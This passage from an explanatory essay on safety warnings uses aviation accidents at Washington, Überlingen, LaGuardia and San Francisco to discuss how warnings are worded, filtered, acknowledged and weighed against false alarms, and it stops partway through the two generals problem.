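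After investigating the JFK incident, the NTSB replaced A-00-66 with three new recommendations, listed on its *Runway Safety* page. In A-24-4, it asks the FAA to work with manufacturers on a cockpit system that alerts crews, by sight and sound, to traffic on a runway or taxiway and traffic coming in to land. A-24-5 would require the system in newly certificated transport-category airplanes, and A-24-6 would require owners to fit it to existing ones. The original recommendation was for a system at airports. Moving the equipment into aircraft makes sense because crews who have it would no longer depend on which airports had installed a warning system. The change also moves much of the cost to the airlines.

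Some cockpit alerting systems already on sale compare the aircraft's position with a stored map and announce, for example, "Caution taxiway" if the crew is about to land on a taxiway. In the FAA's *Runway Safety Alerting Subgroup Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2024), a committee of industry and government representatives recommended requiring such alerts in newly built large airliners but could not agree on whether to require them in existing ones.

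Those alerts would not have warned the Delta crew at JFK, who were on the right runway. A collision alert such as "Traffic on runway" also requires the positions of other aircraft. These can come from ADS-B, a system in which each aircraft broadcasts its position (ADS-B Out) and suitably equipped aircraft receive the broadcasts (ADS-B In). The committee wanted collision alerts in new aircraft once standards existed, partly because of the delay between an alert in the tower and a response in the cockpit. For existing aircraft, it asked the FAA only to encourage airlines to buy the alerts. It gave the start date of both requirements for new aircraft as "TBD".

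In November 2026, following the JFK investigation, the FAA recommended a simpler measure, runway crossing callouts, to charter and fractional-ownership operators, according to the trade news outlet AIN (*FAA Recommends Runway Crossing Callouts for Part 135 and 91K Operators*, 2026). The NTSB had suggested that crews say aloud the number of each runway they are about to cross. This could well have helped the 777's crew notice their mistake, but it would not tell anyone that another aircraft was coming.

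### The Washington midair collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* attributes much of the blame to decisions the FAA had made long before that night, and its statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach path. A helicopter at the route's maximum height over the east bank of the river would have passed about 75 feet below a jet approaching runway 33. Warnings were the last defence against a hazard that the FAA should have eliminated by design.

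They failed at several stages of the delivery chain. The details below come from *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, in which NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the full analysis.

The first failure was that the controller warned only one of the two crews. He was handling both the airplanes and the helicopters by himself. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter's crew about a jet "circling to runway three three", but he never told the jet's crew about the helicopter. He said afterwards that he had intended to, but he had other work to do first. In those two minutes, he and the aircraft on his frequencies exchanged 29 transmissions, and the number of aircraft he was responsible for rose to 12.

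Radio interference removed the word "circling" from the message to the helicopter's crew, so they heard only that the jet was heading "for runway three three". Most northbound arrivals flew straight in to runway 1, and only 5 to 7% landed on runway 33. "Circling" would have suggested that this jet was about to leave the line of arriving aircraft and cross the helicopter's route. Without it, the crew had to work that out from the runway number.

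The helicopter's instructor pilot replied almost immediately that he had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, meaning that his crew would watch the jet and keep clear of it. At that point the jet was one of several lights clustered near the horizon. The NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified it and was probably looking at the wrong aircraft. His reply was worse than no reply because it led the controller to believe that the helicopter would stay out of the jet's way.

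The crews might have noticed the danger if they had overheard each other, but helicopters and airplanes transmitted on separate frequencies. Both crews could hear the controller, but not each other. In September 2008, a shared frequency had helped prevent a collision in Allentown, Pennsylvania. A regional jet's crew were already accelerating for takeoff when they heard the pilot of a small Cessna say that he had missed his turn off the runway. They saw the Cessna ahead, abandoned the takeoff at about 120 knots and swerved, and they estimated that they missed it by 10 feet. At Washington, a shared frequency would have let the helicopter's crew hear the jet's crew accept the circling approach. It would also have made people more likely to transmit at once and block each other, and the NTSB asked the FAA to study the trade-off before changing the practice.

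About 26 seconds before the collision, an automatic conflict alert went off in the tower. The controller was talking with another helicopter and responded about six seconds later by asking the Black Hawk's crew whether they had the jet in sight. He then told them to "pass behind that CRJ", using the jet's model name. At that moment someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds. This kind of aircraft radio can't receive while transmitting, so the crew missed "pass behind that", the part that told them what to do.

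The instructor pilot again said that he had the aircraft in sight. About six seconds before the collision, he told the pilot to come left, adding "I think that's why he's asking". Moving left would have taken the helicopter away from aircraft approaching runway 1, but the jet was coming from the left.

FAA rules required the controller to issue a safety alert when two aircraft were dangerously close. The alert should have given the other aircraft's position, offered the pilot a way to avoid the collision if there was one, and ended with the word "immediately". He issued no alert to either aircraft. The NTSB concluded that with a standard alert, either crew could have acted to avert the collision. It suggested that he asked a question instead because this took less thought than working out the other aircraft's direction and distance and a safe manoeuvre. This seems likely, and it is a serious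 weakness of relays that they may be too busy to compose a good warning when it is most urgent.

The NTSB recommended radio equipment that reveals when one transmission may have blocked another. Since the 1990s, the FAA has had a technical standard for preventing simultaneous transmissions from blocking a channel, but only one manufacturer has obtained approval under it.

### What direct alerts would have added

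The jet did receive one direct warning. About 20 seconds before the collision, its collision avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic". The crew would have had to look at a display during a busy part of the approach to find out where the traffic was, and they had been trained not to manoeuvre on this kind of alert alone. They saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

The NTSB simulated what other equipment would have done. The table puts the simulated alerts alongside the real ones.

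| Time before collision | Warning | Recipient | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 s | "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" | Jet's crew | Simulated; the jet had no ADS-B In |
| 48 s | Alert from a tablet app | Helicopter's crew | Simulated; the crew were probably not watching their tablets and could not have heard them |
| 35 s | "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, two miles" | Jet's crew | Simulated; the jet had no ADS-B In |
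| About 26 s | Conflict alert in the tower | Controller | Real; he responded six seconds later |
| About 20 s | "Traffic, traffic" | Jet's crew | Real; gave no direction |
| 17 s | "Pass behind that CRJ" | Helicopter's crew | Real; mostly blocked |

The first ADS-B alert would have come 40 seconds before the one the jet's crew received, and it would have shown them where to look. They might still not have avoided the helicopter, because they would have had to pick out its lights from those of the city and decide that it was a threat. The helicopter also wasn't broadcasting its position by ADS-B that night, so the 59-second warning depends on the jet getting that position some other way, such as from ground stations that rebroadcast radar data.

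Congress considered two bills to make ADS-B In compulsory. The ROTOR Act passed the Senate unanimously in December 2025. The Pentagon endorsed it later that month but withdrew its support days before the House took it up, citing "significant unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks", according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. The House voted in February 2026 under a fast-track procedure that required a two-thirds majority, and the bill fell one vote short, 264 to 133, according to AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act*.

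The House then turned to its own, broader bill, the ALERT Act. The NTSB (2026) said it could not support the original text, partly because the bill would not have fully carried out the board's recommendation on ADS-B In. Lawmakers amended the text, the board withdrew that criticism, and the House passed the bill in April by 396 votes to 10. Families of the victims still objected that the bill relied on technology that was not ready for sale and that operators would respond by asking for waivers.

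On 17 November 2026, the leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on any aircraft equipped with ADS-B Out, as Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. They had not decided what to require of military aircraft, a serious gap because one of the two aircraft at Washington was military. Congress still has to pass the combined bill, and Senator Ted Cruz hopes it will do so by the end of the year. Even then, owners may have several years to comply, because the Senate's version set a deadline of 31 December 2031, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026).

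### When the cockpit and the controller disagree

The alerts in the NTSB's simulation would only have told the pilots where to look, so they could hardly have contradicted the controller. A direct warning is much more likely to contradict the controller when it tells the actor what to do. The main example is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners have carried for decades and which produced the "Traffic, traffic" call at Washington.

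A TCAS unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and the reply includes the other aircraft's altitude. The unit divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the aircraft are closest. For example, two jets 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds. When the time becomes short, the unit issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.

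If two units chose separately, both might issue instructions to climb. To prevent this, the first unit to select a direction sends the other a message ruling out that direction. If the first unit selects a climb, the message bars the second aircraft from passing above, so the second unit selects a descent. If both units make the same choice at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address, a number unique to each aircraft, reverses its choice. The crews do not need to speak to each other or to a controller.

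This coordination works only if both crews follow the advice. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working alone at two screens, and much of his attention was on a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert on his display and the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup line was faulty.

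A controller at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe still had a working alert, and he saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision, with plenty of time left for a warning. He phoned Zurich repeatedly but could not get through because the line was dead. He could not warn the crews directly either, because both were listening to Zurich's frequency and not to his.

The Zurich controller noticed the conflict himself 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued an instruction to climb to the Tupolev's crew and an instruction to descend to the Boeing's crew. The Boeing descended. A member of the Tupolev's crew pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the controller, who could not see it, repeated his instruction to descend, and they kept going down. The aircraft collided at about 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

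The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. Under the controller's instructions, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level, and under the TCAS instructions, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. Instead, the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The rules of the time did not make clear which source took priority, and the Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid.

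In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. A later version of TCAS was also better at reversing its advice when one aircraft was not following it.

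Giving TCAS priority in the last seconds is sensible because its data are usually fresher than a controller's radar picture and the two aircraft's units have already coordinated compatible manoeuvres. The controller remains in charge the rest of the time. Airlines now train their crews accordingly. The company that operated the jet at Washington taught its pilots to follow a resolution advisory promptly, even against a controller's instructions, and the NTSB thought the crew would probably have followed one if they had received it.

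### False alarms and the cost of equipment

The pilots did not receive a resolution advisory because TCAS suppresses these advisories when an aircraft is descending below 900 feet, and the two aircraft met at about 278 feet. The designers of TCAS wanted to avoid false alarms, because aircraft near an airport often pass close to each other safely.

Without such limits, crews and controllers would soon learn to ignore the alarms. In the half hour before the Washington accident, the conflict alert was audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. Homendy cited earlier research estimating that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, which the controller did not need.

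Cockpit alerts could easily become as familiar. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month. An alert for every such encounter would have sounded about 15,000 times in those 39 months, and none of the encounters ended in a collision. Many of the alerts would still have been useful, since pilots want to know about a helicopter that close. But if every alert had included an instruction to climb, crews would have had to abandon landings many times a day.

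The tolerable rate of false alarms therefore depends on what the crew must do in response. A spoken position requires only a glance, so it can come early and fairly often. An order to manoeuvre has to be much rarer. Better prediction can allow both to come sooner or at lower heights. In the NTSB's simulations, the successor to TCAS gave the jet's crew a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier. When it could also issue resolution advisories down to 300 feet, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90%. These simulations replayed only one accident and can't show how many needless manoeuvres the lower limit would cause elsewhere, so the NTSB was right to ask the FAA to study the change before requiring it.

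Cost is a stronger objection to equipping old aircraft than new ones. The FAA's committee noted that some older aircraft have outdated electronics and too few years left in service to justify a refit. It also reported that many airlines were putting off ADS-B In because they doubted the FAA would make the air traffic control upgrades needed to get its full benefit. But some warnings cost little because the equipment is already aboard. In June 2022, a United Airlines crew landed on the wrong runway at Pittsburgh in an aircraft whose alerting system had an option that could have warned them, but the airline had not selected it.

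For private pilots, the usual solution is a cheap portable receiver. The ALERT Act would allow portable units for many private flights, according to AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026). That is reasonable for a light aircraft whose pilot can hear and see the device, but it would be a poor solution for a military helicopter. The Black Hawk's crew already had tablets that could show nearby traffic, but pilots from their unit told investigators that they rarely looked at them on low-level routes because flying took too much attention. The tablets' audio was not connected to the crew's helmets, and the helicopter was too loud for them to hear it otherwise.

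## Wording and filtering warnings so the right actor responds

A warning can reach the right radio and still fail because the people listening don't know it is for them. This seems to have happened at LaGuardia Airport in New York on the night of 22 March 2026, when a landing Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck crossing the runway. The collision killed both pilots, and 39 people went to hospital. The account below relies mainly on the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), whose findings may change. According to KSL's *2 air traffic controllers left work early the night of crash*, from late August, the final report was unlikely to appear for another six months.

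### "Stop, stop, stop"

Seven emergency vehicles had to cross runway 4 to reach a United Airlines jet with a strong odour in its cabin, Funk reported in *NTSB says firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia collision* (2026). The runway controller cleared them to cross about two minutes after clearing an Air Canada jet to land there. The only other controller on duty was coordinating the emergency, so one person was speaking to aircraft and vehicles on two frequencies.

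| Time (p.m.) | Before the collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:36:51 | 33 s | Red lights come on in the pavement at the crossing; the leading truck is standing about 460 feet from the runway |
| 11:37:04 | 20 s | The controller clears the vehicles to cross; the jet is about 4,400 feet from the crossing |
| 11:37:07 | 17 s | The truck's crew repeat the clearance and start moving |
| 11:37:12 | 12 s | The controller gives a taxiing instruction to another airplane, then immediately tells the truck to stop |
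| 11:37:17 | 7 s | The jet's main wheels touch down; the truck has passed the line where vehicles wait, at about 24 miles per hour |
| 11:37:20 | 4 s | The controller tells the truck to stop again; it is just over 100 feet from the runway, at about 29 miles per hour |
| 11:37:21 | 3 s | The red lights go out |
| 11:37:24 | – | The jet hits the truck |

The turret operator of the leading truck, call sign Truck 1, told investigators that he heard "stop stop stop" on the tower frequency but did not know who it was for. He then heard "Truck 1 stop stop stop", realised that it was for his own crew, and noticed that they were already on the runway. In Funk's transcript of the first call, the controller says "stop" four times before "Truck 1". The call also came straight after an instruction to an airplane, so a listener could easily have assumed that the airplane had to stop.

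The delay probably mattered. Funk puts the first call nine seconds before the crash. If the truck was accelerating steadily, it was then about 300 feet from the runway and travelling at about 20 miles per hour. A driver who took two seconds to react and then slowed by 3 metres per second every second would have stopped in about 100 feet. By the second call, the same driver would have needed nearly 180 feet to stop and had little more than 100 feet left before the runway. A heavy truck on wet pavement might take longer to stop, but the first call still left a good margin.

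Word order can't be the whole explanation, since the first call included the truck's name and the truck kept accelerating. The turret operator was not driving, and the NTSB's interview summary has no account from the driver. Another firefighter, who was driving Truck 7, also saw the jet and called "stop stop stop" over the radio. As far as her account shows, that warning didn't name anyone either.

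### The silent alert and the red lights

Two automatic systems could have helped. ASDE-X, the surveillance system that had alerted the tower at JFK in 2023, raised no alert at LaGuardia. None of the seven vehicles had a transponder, so the system relied on radar to tell them apart. They were close together, and their radar targets kept merging and separating. The display showed only two targets. Without a reliable track for the truck, the system could not predict that the truck and the jet would meet.

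The red runway entrance lights did work. ASDE-X switches them on when an aircraft is approaching, wherever the vehicles are, so the missing transponders made no difference. Unlike the radio call, the lights were clear without a name, because a red light across a taxiway obviously applies to whoever is on it. They came on while the trucks were standing still and stayed on until Truck 1 was almost at the runway's edge. The crew had been cleared to go, but the red lights meant they should wait. The NTSB has not yet explained why they went.

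The lights went out about three seconds before the collision, as designed. The system turns them off two to three seconds before an aircraft reaches each crossing. That is reasonable if vehicles are waiting at the line, but much less so if a truck is already rolling towards the runway at 29 miles per hour, because a driver who looks up at that moment sees no warning.

Truck 1 also had a tablet that showed nearby aircraft and vehicles and could alert the crew when they approached a runway, but it could not warn of a collision. The crew would have learned nothing new from an alert that sounds at every runway, since they had just asked to cross one.

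### What to say first

A usable warning states who it is for, what to do, what the hazard is, where the hazard is, when the warning applies and when it ends. An urgent spoken warning should give these six parts in this order.

The name comes first because people on a shared frequency ignore most of what they hear until they hear their own call sign, so they may miss anything said before it. Leaving out the name is safe only if everyone who can hear the warning should do the same thing, as with a fire alarm. That was not true at LaGuardia, where an airplane that stopped in response to the call might have stopped in a dangerous place.

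The action comes right after the recipient's name because the recipient may not hear the rest. "Truck 1, stop" takes about a second and is enough to prevent a collision. "Truck 1, there is a jet landing on runway 4" takes longer, and the crew still has to work out whether to brake or hurry across.

Stating the hazard and its location lets the recipient check the instruction and choose another action if they can't follow it. A pilot told to turn left needs to know if the other aircraft is on the left. This is a good reason to put the position before the action in some warnings, as the FAA's standard safety alert for pilots does. But that order works only if there is time for the whole message. A controller with five seconds left should give the name and the action, then repeat them.

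Times matter more in written warnings because people may read them hours later. The recipient needs to know when someone observed the hazard and when it will become dangerous. El Faro's captain had two storm positions and probably did not realise which was newer. With an expiry time, people know when they can stop avoiding the hazard, and software can remove the warning before it becomes clutter.

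### The Common Alerting Protocol

Emergency agencies already have a standard data format for warnings, the *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (CAP), which the standards body OASIS published in 2010. One CAP message can set off sirens, phone alerts, road signs and television captions. The format's fields cover all six parts, but senders may leave several of them empty.

| Part | CAP fields | Must the sender fill them in? |
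|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | *audience*, *addresses* | Only *addresses*, and only for private alerts |
| What to do | *responseType* (such as "Evacuate" or "Avoid"), *instruction* | No |
| What the hazard is | *event*, *urgency*, *severity*, *certainty* | Yes, in any message that describes an event |
| Where it is | *areaDesc*, with an optional polygon or circle | Only if the message includes an area section |
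| When it applies | *sent*, *effective*, *onset* | Only *sent* |
| When it ends | *expires* | No; without it, each recipient decides |

A sender can issue a valid CAP message reporting an extreme, immediate and confirmed danger without telling anyone what to do about it. This is reasonable because sensors also use the format to report to monitoring centres, and a message from a tsunami sensor needs no instructions. But an organisation that uses CAP to warn people should make *audience*, *instruction* and *expires* compulsory in its own rules.

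CAP is better at handling recipients who need to do different things. OASIS gives the example of an industrial fire that might cause an explosion. People within half a mile have to leave, people downwind have to stay indoors, and nearby aircraft have to stay above 2,500 feet. Telling all of them to evacuate could put the people downwind in greater danger. The sender can instead put several information blocks in one message, each with its own area and instruction.

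The standard also has a *headline* field, because some displays show nothing else. OASIS advises making the headline direct and actionable, and suggests a limit of about 160 characters. This is good advice for any written warning, since people often read only the first line.

### The closed runway at San Francisco

Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, Air Canada flight 759 was approaching San Francisco with 140 people aboard. The crew had clearance to land on runway 28R but lined up with the parallel taxiway C, where four airliners were waiting. The Air Canada jet flew over the first at about 100 feet and descended to about 60 feet near the second before climbing away. These details come from the NTSB's *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018).

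The airport has two parallel runways, 28L on the left and 28R on the right. That night, 28L was closed and its lights were off. The captain saw 28R lit, with the lights of a taxiway to its right, and mistook the runway for 28L and the taxiway for 28R. If he had remembered that 28L was closed, he would have been much more likely to notice the mistake.

The crew had received notice of the closure twice. Before departure, it was on page 8 of a 27-page package, with the key words in bold and "NEW" in red. During the flight, it was in a cockpit message of 14 unbroken lines in capital letters, running from the end of line 8 to the start of line 9. The first officer could not recall the notice. The captain said he had seen it before the flight but did not remember it when he needed it.

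The NTSB pointed out that people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. It cited the crew's ineffective review of the notices in its statement of probable cause and the airline's presentation of them as a contributing factor. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, was harsher about the system. He wrote that fear of legal liability leads it to list every notice that might conceivably affect a flight, after which people blame the pilot for "not finding the needle in the haystack".

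Landsberg's criticism is largely fair, although the layout was only one of the problems. The captain had been awake for more than 19 hours, and both pilots expected to see two open runways because they had always seen two. The board also found several reports in which other pilots blamed confusing layouts for mistakes. These reports show that the problem is not unique to this crew, but they can't show how common it is because pilots file them voluntarily.

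The wording was a problem too. The notice read "RWY 10R/28L CLSD", where 10R is the same runway in the opposite direction. This was accurate, but the crew was not going to land on 28L, so the notice looked irrelevant. They had to work out for themselves that closing one runway would make a taxiway easier to mistake for the other. A better warning would have said so:

> Crews landing on runway 28R at San Francisco: tune the instrument landing system and check that you are lined up with 28R. The parallel runway, 28L, is closed and unlit, so taxiway C, to the right of 28R, may look like a runway. This warning applies from 11 p.m. on 7 July to 8 a.m. on 8 July.

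The end time here is only an example. The instrument landing system (ILS) sends a radio signal that shows whether an aircraft is lined up with the runway. The first officer had missed the step of tuning it, and the captain had not noticed. For a display that shows only a headline, the warning can be shortened to 111 characters: "Landing on 28R: tune the ILS and check alignment. 28L is closed and dark, and taxiway C may look like a runway."

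The full version is far longer than the original, and a package with every notice written out like this would be even harder to read. Only the few notices that should change what the crew does are worth the extra space, and someone who knows both the airport and the approach has to identify them. The NTSB asked the FAA to bring in human factors experts to work out how to organise and prioritise flight information, and then to help airlines use the results (recommendation A-18-24).

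### A new system for the same notices

The FAA has since begun replacing the system that distributes these notices, known as NOTAMs. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Completes Phase One Overhaul* (2026), American authorities issue more than 4 million of them a year, which works out to about 11,000 a day.

The immediate reason for the overhaul was reliability. In January 2023, a corrupted database file brought down the old system, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide for about 90 minutes. It launched the first part of a cloud-based replacement in September 2025 and shut down one of the two old systems in April 2026. In May, the department said the other would close later in the year, leaving the new service as the only authoritative source. On its *NOTAM Management Service (NMS)* page, the FAA also promises near-real-time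 data exchange, so a notice of a sudden closure should reach airlines faster.

None of this makes the notices easier to read. Ryan (2026) reported in *NOTAM System Changeover Expected April 18* that they would keep their current format for now and that users should notice no operational difference. In May, AVweb's *FAA Completes First Phase Of NOTAM System Overhaul* reported that the FAA had not released details of any future improvements to formatting or filtering. The overhaul improves the send and receive stages of the delivery chain, but Air Canada 759's crew received their notice twice and had trouble at the next stage. The new system could still make better filtering easier to add, and the FAA should treat adding it as part of the overhaul.

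### Why most warnings about rare hazards are false

Better wording helps people use the warnings they read, but they may stop paying attention if most warnings are false, which can happen even with a very good detector.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous. A detector catches 99% of the dangerous actions, and it also raises a false alarm for 1% of the safe ones. In a million actions, the results would be:

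| | Actions | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 99 |
| Safe | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 warnings, or about 1 in 100, are true, because the safe actions are so numerous that 1% of them far outnumber all the dangerous ones. This is the base-rate problem, in which the share of true warnings depends on how common the hazard is as well as on how good the detector is.

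Catching every dangerous action would add only one true warning and leave the share of warnings that are true almost unchanged. To make half the warnings true, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%. Adding a second detector with the same accuracy could do this if the detectors' errors were independent and the system warned only when both detected a hazard. The system would then give about 98 true warnings and 100 false ones, and miss two hazards instead of one. But two detectors that use the same radar are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement could be much smaller.

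A warning that is true only 1% of the time can still be well worth obeying. If a truck stopped for every such warning, it would make about 100 needless stops for each real hazard. At 30 seconds a stop, it would wait about 50 minutes to avoid one collision with a jet.

The tradeoff gets worse if people stop responding to warnings. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly to alarms, or to ignore them, after too many false or irrelevant ones. If drivers obeyed only half the warnings in the example, the detector would prevent about 50 of the 100 accidents. A less sensitive detector that caught 80% of the hazards would prevent 76 if drivers obeyed 95% of its warnings.

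These response rates are invented, and the real ones are hard to infer from counts of false alarms. In the research that Homendy cited after the Washington collision, most conflict alerts were nuisances. That makes fatigue a reasonable worry, but it doesn't show how much those alerts slowed controllers down. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to compare people's responses to real alarms after different numbers of false ones.

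Fear of false alarms can also lead an organisation to reject a useful warning too early. Years before the San Francisco incident, the NTSB had recommended that the FAA consider adapting ASDE-X to alert towers when an aircraft was about to land on a taxiway. The FAA declined, partly because it expected more false alerts. The NTSB objected that the FAA had reached this conclusion without doing the review. When the FAA did test such alerts at Seattle in February 2018, they came early enough for controllers to respond, and none of the test approaches produced a false alarm. The agency began using the alerts there that May.

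The board was right to ask for a test, but a clean result on a limited number of approaches is weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate than it seems. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an airport would need about 30,000 safe approaches without a false alarm. Only routine use can provide that many, so an airport that introduces an alert should keep counting false alarms.

### Filtering without losing the warning that matters

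Showing people only the relevant warnings reduces the number they receive, but it can also miss hazards. In the earlier example, suppose that 5% of the actions take place near runways and that these include 95 of the 100 dangerous ones. If the system checks only those actions, it gives about 593 warnings instead of 10,098, and about 1 in 6 is true instead of 1 in 100. But it misses about six hazards instead of one, because it never checks the five dangerous actions that occur elsewhere.

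Whether this is an improvement depends on how people respond. If they already obeyed every warning, the filter would cause five extra accidents. If the filter raised the share of warnings they obeyed from 50% to 90%, the warnings would prevent about 85 accidents instead of 50. An organisation should therefore measure responses before and after it adds a filter, because a fall in the number of warnings doesn't by itself show that anyone is safer.

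Filtering by route is usually the safest choice. A crew flying from Toronto to San Francisco doesn't need notices about Miami, and software can remove them without any analysis of the hazard. But a crew that diverts to another airport needs notices the filter removed, so the filter has to run again whenever the plan changes, and it should include likely alternatives from the start.

Filtering by role, or by what the recipient is about to do, removes more clutter but is riskier. Once Air Canada 759's crew knew they would land on 28R, a filter could have shown them only the notices about 28R, hiding the one they most needed, which was about 28L. A safer filter would also keep notices about neighbouring runways and taxiways, since pilots can mistake one for another, but its designer would have to know about that kind of mistake in advance.

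Severity is the easiest filter to apply because CAP messages already carry a code for it. American rules for sending CAP alerts to mobile phones let through only events coded "Extreme" or "Severe" for severity and "Immediate" or "Expected" for urgency. That makes sense for a message that may wake a whole city, but it would work badly for runway notices, because the sender rates the event without knowing each recipient's situation. An overnight runway closure for maintenance is a minor event for the airport, but one such closure nearly contributed to a disaster for a tired crew. Senders may also start to exaggerate severity if they learn that anything below "Severe" goes unread.

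For these reasons, sorting warnings is generally better than deleting them. The few that should change the recipient's next action can go at the top, with the rest grouped below and still available. Some kinds should be impossible to switch off, as navigational warnings are on a ship's NAVTEX receiver. When the filter lacks the information to decide, it should show the warning, as a ship's satellite terminal does when it has gone too long without a position update.

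At LaGuardia, by contrast, ASDE-X stayed silent when it could not track the vehicles. A full collision alert for every blurred group of radar targets would have produced many false alarms, so requiring a reliable track first makes some sense. But the controllers could not tell from the silence whether the system had found the crossing clear or had been unable to check it. If the display had plainly stated that the system could not track the vehicles on taxiway D, the controllers would have known to look out of the window before clearing anyone to cross.

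## Confirming receipt and escalating when no answer comes

A sender who gets no reply to a warning can't tell what the silence means, just as the controllers at LaGuardia couldn't tell what their alarm's silence meant. The recipient may already be driving clear, may never have received the message, or may have replied on a line that has failed. An acknowledgement removes some of this doubt, but how much depends on what the recipient has confirmed.

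### Four kinds of acknowledgement

| Acknowledgement | What the sender learns | What may still go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | The message reached the recipient's equipment | Nobody looks at it | A phone network's delivery receipt |
| Displayed | The message was on a screen or someone opened it | The reader misunderstands it or thinks it is for someone else | A "read" mark on an email |
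| Understood | The recipient can repeat the instruction correctly | The recipient can't act, or puts it off | A driver answers "stopping short of runway 4" |
| Acted on | The recipient has done what the warning asked | The action was the wrong one, or came too late | A foreman reports that everyone is off the deck |

Equipment can send the first two automatically, so they are easy to get and easy to overrate. If El Faro's satellite terminal had reported at 22:53 that it had printed the new hurricane advisory, the report would have been true even though the captain was in his cabin.

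The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, sent back a receipt for every message it delivered. Saltzer, Reed and Clark wrote in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that applications never found these receipts very helpful, because a great deal could go wrong between the delivery of a message and the completion of the action it requested. The useful acknowledgement was "I did it" or "I didn't", and only the receiving program could send it. For warnings, "I didn't" can be more valuable, since a sender who learns that a recipient's truck won't start can send help.

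An acknowledgement from a relay shows only that the relay has the message. Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that checked each message for errors on every hop between gateway computers. Programmers assumed that these checks protected their files all the way. But one gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data inside its own memory, where no check applied, and it gradually corrupted the source files of an operating system. The owners had to find the damage by comparing the files with old printed listings.

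At the Key Bridge, the dispatcher, the duty officer and the police at the bridge could all have truthfully confirmed that they had the pilot's warning without the pilot learning whether it had reached the road crew. A relay should therefore send one reply when it receives the warning and another when the person who must act on it has answered, quoting that person's own words if possible. The sender should keep the escalation timer running until the second reply arrives.

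### Readback and closed-loop communication

Radio users confirm understanding with a readback, in which the recipient repeats the important parts of the message, including their own call sign, and the sender listens for mistakes and corrects them. The sender's part is easy to neglect because a busy person tends to hear the answer they expect. "Roger" is much weaker than a readback because it shows only that the recipient heard something. At Washington, a full readback could have revealed that the helicopter crew had missed words in blocked radio calls.

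A readback can't reveal that the original message was wrong. The crew of Truck 1 at LaGuardia correctly repeated a mistaken clearance to cross. A readback also takes a few seconds, which the recipient of an urgent warning should spend braking. In that case, the controller can watch for the truck to slow down, which is a better acknowledgement.

Hospital teams use a similar method called closed-loop communication. During a resuscitation, the team leader asks a nurse by name to give 1 milligram of adrenaline. The nurse repeats the drug and dose, the leader confirms them, and the nurse reports back after giving the drug. This last report matters because it confirms that the nurse has acted on the request as well as understood it. Using a name prevents everyone from assuming that someone else is drawing up the syringe.

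Confirming receipt is harder when the sender and the recipient are in different buildings, as a radiologist and the doctor who ordered a scan usually are. *The rules of actionable reporting* advises radiologists to deliver the more urgent reports in conversation, if only to confirm that the doctor has seen them. It also describes a poll of 96 delegates at the European Congress of Radiology in 2026, in which 45% had no formal policy for alerting the doctor and only 53% would communicate an unexpected cancer. The delegates may not be typical of radiologists, but they are probably no worse at alerting doctors than radiologists who don't attend.

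### What no exchange of messages can guarantee

No number of acknowledgements can make everybody certain, as a puzzle called the two generals problem shows. Two divisions of an army are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. Neither general will attack without being certain that the other will too.

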